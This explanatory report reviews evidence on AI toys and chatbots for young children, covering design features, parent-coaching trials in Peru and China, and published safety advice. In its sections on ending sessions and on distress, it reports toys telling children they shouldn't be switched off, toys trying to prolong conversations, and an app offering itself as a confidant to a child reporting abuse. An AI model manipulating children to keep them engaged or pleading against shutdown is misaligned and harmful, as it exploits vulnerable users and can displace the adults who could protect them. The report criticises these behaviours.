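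| Following the child's topic and expanding on it | Longer conversations from 2, better understanding of stories from 3 | 2 to 6 | Two-year-olds kept talking when a robot's replies were relevant, and story questions raised preschoolers' comprehension | Moderate |
| Seeing what the child sees | Easier word learning, if the toy names the right object | 1 to 3 | The youngest toddlers learned a word only if they had to touch the spot where the object was | Low |
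| A physical body | Easier links between words and solid objects, but little comfort | 1 to 3 | Toddlers copied what robots did with objects, though they copied people more | Low |
| Fitting replies to distress | Less upset in the moment, with an unknown effect on whether the child tells an adult | 3 to 6 | A cheerful reply to a sad child ignored his feelings | Low |
| Constant agreement | Less practice at compromise, mainly for children with few playmates | 3 to 6 | Children insulted toys that stayed friendly whatever they did | Low |
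| Claims of friendship and love | More confusion about what the toy feels, and no extra learning | 3 to 6 | Five- and six-year-olds already credited an AI character with many feelings | Low |
| Memory across sessions | Better-matched lessons, but a stronger bond and a harder loss | 4 to 6 | Children copied a robot more when its stories matched their language level | Low |
| Prompts to continue or to stop | Longer or shorter use, and so more or less displacement | 3 to 6 | Some toys tried to keep adult testers talking, but nobody has measured the effect on children | Low |
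| Prompts that bring in a parent or another child | More learning and more family talk | 2 to 6 | Kindergartners gained most when a parent and a robot read with them | Moderate for parents, low for other children |

### Features that help a child learn

The best reply time depends on age, because a babbling baby needs a quick answer while a three-year-old needs time to finish her sentence. She would probably use longer sentences with a toy that waited longer. The toy could nod or hum while it waited to show that it was still listening, though researchers would have to test how long children of each age will wait.

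The toy's reply should depend on what the child said. Speech therapists teach parents to use expansions, which repeat a child's words and add to them. If a toddler says "dog run", her father might answer, "Yes, the dog's running home." In *The Effects of a Parent-Implemented Language Intervention on Late-Talkers' Expressive Skills*, trained parents of late talkers (toddlers who say few words for their age) used more responses and expansions than parents in a control group. They also spent more of their reading time talking with the child instead of reading the text aloud, and this change was linked to children using more words and a wider variety of them. That link came from a statistical analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between trained and untrained parents.

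An AI character may not need open-ended conversation to help children learn. In Brookings' webinar *AI in the Nursery* (2026), the paediatrician Tiffany Munzer described AI characters that ask a child about a video clip and then confirm the answer or add to it. The software uses AI to interpret the child's words but chooses its reply from a few prerecorded ones. Children learned language, science or maths better with such a character than without one. Munzer said the benefits have mostly appeared in preschoolers and older children.

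A camera would let a toy name whatever a toddler is holding, but this would help her learn only if the toy keeps her attention on that object. According to *Parent–Toddler Behavior and Language Differ When Reading Electronic and Print Picture Books*, a meta-analysis found that animations and sound effects in electronic books supported vocabulary and comprehension, while built-in games and spots that trigger on-screen events detracted from learning. A toy bear that recognises a cup should therefore talk about the cup and not start a cup-themed quiz. Designers could avoid filming a child's bedroom by giving the bear its own cup and spoon with electronic tags that it can detect.

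The bear's body helps in a similar way, because the child can hold the paw while the bear names it. Its body is less useful for comfort, because a soft toy can't stroke a baby or pick her up.

### Features that shape the relationship

Most of the dispute about AI companions concerns how they behave as friends, where the evidence is weakest. One concern is that a child used to constant agreement will expect it from people. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* offers some evidence that habits learned with machines can carry over to other conversations. A conversational agent taught children to say "bungo", a nonsense word, to make it speak faster. The children then talked with a second agent, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom slowed down at some point. Children readily used the word in these new conversations without prompting.

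However, a child might say "bungo" to her mother as a joke, knowing that her mother isn't a machine. A child who expected people always to agree with her would also meet resistance the first time her mother said no. In another webinar, Brookings' *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), Kathy Hirsh-Pasek pointed out that children meet friction all the time, such as when another child gets to the swing first or a parent takes them to the supermarket. An hour with an agreeable bear would remove little of that friction, except perhaps for a child who spends little time with other children.

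Designers could make the bear disagree more often, but Dana Suskind warned in the same webinar that nobody understands friction well enough to build it into a product. A father refuses his daughter a third biscuit because she has had two and dinner is in ten minutes. A bear that refused requests at random would frustrate her without teaching her anything about other people's reasons. It would be safer for the bear to object only in clear cases, such as insults.

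Claims of friendship are easier to remove, because none of the reading trials depended on them. Jenny Gibson, who co-led the Cambridge study, told Dezeen that a toy could respond to "I love you" by calling the remark sweet, explaining that it is a toy and a bot without feelings like the child's, and saying that the child can give it a hug. She added that families would need to test this. The explanation is honest, but a three-year-old may notice the invitation to hug more.

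Removing every sign of warmth could make it harder for children to learn from an AI companion, since rapport may have helped them learn from the robot Green. But a toy can sound pleased with a child's idea without telling her it missed her while she was at nursery.

Designers could also separate memory used for teaching from memory of a child's personal life. A toy can remember which words a child has learned and use them again in the next story without remembering that her grandmother is ill. Common Sense Media lists memory of past conversations, frequent use of the child's name and apparent concern about the child's activities among the features that create emotional attachment. Current toys also forget so much that they may offer the feeling of a shared history without much of the educational benefit.

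### Ending the conversation or bringing in other people

Hirsh-Pasek said at Brookings that AI toys tell children that the toys missed them and shouldn't be switched off. If such lines work, children will use the toys for longer and have less time for other activities. A toy bear that ends a dragon story by suggesting the child build the dragon's cave from cushions should have the opposite effect. Nobody has compared these two ways of ending a session, but a small trial could do so within weeks by recording how long children keep talking to the toy and what they do afterwards.

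Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the state's new laws include limits on children's chatbot sessions. Limits are useful, but a toy that stops in the middle of a story may upset a four-year-old more than one that finishes the story two minutes late. Some commercial limits are also too loose to protect anyone, since a free allowance of 30 hours a month is about an hour a day.

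Prompts that involve a parent have better evidence. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) describes a long-term study of more than 70 parent–child pairs in which a robot's active participation improved the quality of their conversations. The robot joined them while they read together at home, according to *Data from: Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025). In an American study described by *Exploring Chinese middle-class parents' challenges and coping strategies of dialogic reading*, a character in an electronic book showed 32 parents how to ask questions about the story. Those parents talked significantly more than parents in the control groups.

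Ramone gave parents a specific job. A toy could do the same by saying, "Ask Dad what he was scared of when he was little", and then staying quiet while he answers. Involving another child is harder because current toys mix up who is speaking. The simplest solution may be for the toy to explain a game to two children and then stop talking.

### When good features work against each other

An AI toy that waits for a child to respond, follows her topic and remembers yesterday's story will probably teach her more per minute than one that interrupts. The same features will also make her want to spend more time with it, and could make it harder for her to stop.

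In an invented example, a girl talks with an AI bear for 20 minutes a day, at one turn a minute. Its replies are clumsy, so each turn is worth half as much to her as a turn with a person. A better bear raises the value to 0.8, but she now uses it for an hour. If she would otherwise have played alone, her daily gain rises from the equivalent of 10 human turns to 48. If the bear replaces ordinary time without a screen, at the Australian average of about 1.3 human turns a minute, her daily loss grows from 16 turns to 30. A maker can reduce this loss by improving the replies and ending the session after a story or two.

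Gentle, sensible replies to distress create a different problem, because they give a child a reason to confide in the toy. When Gabbo answered sadness with cheerfulness, the child got no comfort, but he also had little reason to bring the toy his next worry. Emily Goodacre, Gibson's colleague, told the University of Cambridge that children may talk to toys about their feelings "perhaps instead of sharing them with a grown-up". If a child told only the toy that another boy was hitting him at nursery, his mother would not know to speak to the staff.

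In the Brookings webinar, Munzer played an AI app's response to "My mom is hitting me," which her team had typed as a child might say it. The app sensibly suggested telling the child's father or another trusted adult, but added, "You can always talk to me, too. I'm here for you." That offer could make telling an adult seem less urgent to a child in danger.

The best compromise is probably a short, kind reply that sends the child to a person. The toy might say, "That sounds sad. Let's go and tell Daddy." If the child is being abused, the nearest adult may be the abuser, so the toy would need to suggest someone else. Alerts to parents are not a reliable substitute. Common Sense Media found that supposedly real-time notifications about risky content arrived late, and that transcripts for parents left out words without explanation.

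Honesty can also conflict with pretend play. If a child wants to put a toy to bed and it says it never gets tired, the statement is true but spoils the game. Pretence can also be used to keep a child playing, as when a toy says it will be lonely if she leaves. Designers could let the toy play along with needs that the child invents, but prevent it from claiming needs of its own.

### Three ways to use AI with a young child

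Products combine these features into a few basic designs. A companion talks about anything at any hour, remembers the child and presents itself as her friend. A bounded learning tool has a task, such as a story or a counting game, and stops when the task ends. A caregiver coach talks only to the parent, suggesting things to do with the child.

The best argument for a companion is that when no adult is free, it can answer questions no one planned for. A tool that only covers bears won't explain why the moon seems to follow the car. But a companion has most of the features whose predicted effects are uncertain or harmful. Social robots have also had clearer benefits as tutors than as companions.

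For children of about four to six, bounded tools have the most direct evidence, since nearly all the successful reading trials used them. Parents may struggle to buy a good one. Munzer said that the characters in the research, which teams often developed with non-profit groups such as PBS Kids, were not yet on the market. Miko's robot is closer to this design when its open-ended conversation is switched off, but that setting doesn't add good story questions.

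For a baby or toddler, coaching the caregiver makes more sense than either. The parent can see where the child is pointing, follow her gaze and pick her up, so the AI doesn't have to. This design also avoids the problem of the child becoming attached to a machine, although a parent could still spend too long using it.

### Does AI coaching for parents work?

The largest test took place in rural Peru, where Fink, McCoy and colleagues (*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru*, 2026) enrolled 2,461 mothers with babies aged three to nine months. They randomly assigned whole communities to a parenting chatbot, home visits every two weeks, or no added services, and tested the children at about two and a half years old.

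The chatbot sent mothers a weekly message with an activity suited to the child's age. Mothers could also request up to four more activities and ask questions at any time, according to the trial's published plan, *Digital Support Systems to Improve Child Health and Development in Peru*. Experts wrote the content, and the AI chose which items to recommend, based partly on each mother's ratings of earlier ones. The chatbot was therefore much more limited than a modern one that writes its own answers.

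The table shows differences from families who received no added services, with margins of error in brackets.

| Result | Home visits | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Children's overall development, tested directly | 0.17 SD (0.03 to 0.30) | 0.11 SD (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Activities with the child, reported by the mother | 0.29 SD (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.04 SD (−0.05 to 0.12) |
| Emotional support, rated by observers | 0.07 SD (−0.06 to 0.19) | 0.02 SD (−0.08 to 0.11) |
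| Support for learning, rated by observers | 0.11 SD (−0.02 to 0.23) | 0.07 SD (−0.04 to 0.17) |
| Cost per child over 18 months | $654 | $41 |

The chatbot's effect is small. It would put the average child in the chatbot group ahead of about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 57% for home visits. Fink and colleagues had designed the trial around a hoped-for effect of 0.25 SD. But a small gain at $41 per child can still be good value, and the difference between the two programmes could easily be due to chance.

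It is less clear how the chatbot helped. Mothers who used it didn't report doing clearly more activities with their children, and observers saw no reliable change in how mothers and children interacted. The observations may have been too brief to detect a small improvement, or the health advice may have contributed to the benefit. The trial is therefore evidence that the programme as a whole helped children, but not that it did so by making parents more responsive.

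About one in seven families assigned to the chatbot couldn't connect at the first visit, and they tended to be poorer and less educated. Fink and colleagues still counted them in the results, which avoids making the programme look better than it was. Andreana Castellanos, who founded the company behind the chatbot, is one of the trial's authors, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Support from other people can help parents keep using a digital parenting programme. In *Effectiveness of a universal digital–human parenting intervention in promoting early childhood development*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 541 caregivers of children aged three to six at a Chinese preschool. The programme combined short chatbot lessons with online group discussions that headteachers and social workers led once or twice a week. Children received small rewards when their caregivers kept up with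 the lessons. About 60% of caregivers finished every lesson, compared with 0.5% to 28.6% in digital programmes without such support.

After two and a half months, caregivers in the programme reported more early-learning activities and 13% less violence towards their children than the comparison group (margin of error 4 to 20%). Caregivers reported all of these results themselves, and some may have learned which answers sounded right. Fang and colleagues also didn't test the children's language. The chatbot followed fixed rules, so this trial provides even less evidence than the Peruvian one about what generative AI could do.

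Other coaching programmes show that good advice doesn't guarantee better language. In *Failure to replicate effects of parent-delivered early language intervention*, Burgoyne, Boundy and colleagues (2025) tested a programme in which English parents taught their three- and four-year-olds for 20 minutes a day, five days a week, for 30 weeks, a total of 50 hours. The trial of 372 families did not replicate the benefits found in an earlier evaluation.

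The average benefit of parenting programmes may also be smaller than it first appears. *Positive Parenting and Early Childhood Cognition* reports the 0.25 SD average for children's language, but this estimate fell to 0.16 SD after an adjustment for missing studies with disappointing results. If an AI coach matched the average programme, a parent would be unlikely to notice the gain in one child, though it could be useful across a whole country.

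The families who most need help may benefit least. *Supporting Parents to Support Children* describes a text-message programme that improved language only among children who already had stronger skills. Children with weaker skills gained more from the comparison messages, which covered health and well-being. Likewise, the reading chatbot in Beijing helped stronger children. An AI coach might do better to ask whether a child is sleeping and eating well before suggesting rhyming games.

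Newer AI assistants support conversations between parents and children. *PACEE* (2025) presents one that guides parents through talking about a child's emotions. It helped parents reflect and made them more satisfied, but its designers explicitly don't claim that it improved their skill at coaching emotions. In *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026), eight parents of children aged six to eight listened to recordings of their own conversations and marked where they would have wanted AI help.

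Live help could distract the parent from the conversation it is meant to improve. Advice that arrives beforehand, as it did from the chatbot in Peru, should work better for small children. The mothers who received that chatbot also reported no clear increase in their own screen time.

### How the published advice compares

The predictions support some published advice more strongly than the rest. Munzer told parents of six-month-olds that AI toys lack adequate safety and privacy protections at that age, and that families curious about AI should use it to support their parenting. The developmental evidence leads to the same conclusion, because a talking toy can't answer most of a baby's signals.

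The Cambridge researchers recommend that parents play along with AI toys and keep them in shared family spaces. Playing along fits the evidence that children gain more when a parent takes part, and keeping the toy in a shared space makes an adult more likely to overhear a remark such as "I'm sad". But a toy in the living room can interrupt more family conversations than one in a bedroom, so parents should switch it off when no one is using it.

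The researchers also want limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from The Childhood Trust, the charity that commissioned the study, lists this as a task for regulators. It also says AI developers should give access to their language models only to companies that can demonstrate ethical design.

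The recommendation on friendship goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that a toy's claims of friendship change how a child treats people. It is still a good precaution. A toy can teach without claiming to be a friend, so children would lose little if the limit proved unnecessary. If the claims do harm children's relationships, the damage might not show for years.

Common Sense Media goes further, advising against AI toys for children aged five and under and urging caution for those aged six to twelve. Its tests included no children, so they can't establish that age limit. One of its main reasons is that younger children can't reliably distinguish AI from real people. That is too sweeping, because the five- and six-year-olds who met Fluffo, the animated red panda, judged it less capable than a parent. A ban for children under six would also rule out the bounded reading tools that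 helped some three- to five-year-olds understand stories.

The advice is more convincing as a judgement about toys now on sale. They work poorly, many are designed to create attachment, and a parent can ask story questions without a toy. A family loses little by waiting a year or two, but a four-year-old who would otherwise spend her afternoons alone loses more, so an age limit should allow well-tested learning tools. Common Sense Media itself accepts that better-designed toys could in theory help if they avoided emotional dependence, added to human contact instead of replacing it, and were clear about what AI is.

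Hirsh-Pasek (2026), in *When AI Goes to the Nursery*, distinguishes AI products by purpose instead of age, separating social companions from products designed to complement learning. This distinction fits the research better than a single age limit does. She suggests that parents choosing a toy or app ask whether it makes the child active, holds the child's attention without distracting, means something to the child, involves another person and is fun. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) repeats her rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and argues that AI toys often break it. The percentages aren't measurements, but a parent can easily notice whether the child or the toy is doing most of the talking.

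One product can belong to both of Hirsh-Pasek's categories. A toy bear may ask excellent questions about a story and then beg the child not to switch it off. Labels such as "educational" won't help parents much, because makers can use them freely. Regulators could more easily test for particular behaviours, such as whether the bear lets a child leave the first time she says goodbye.
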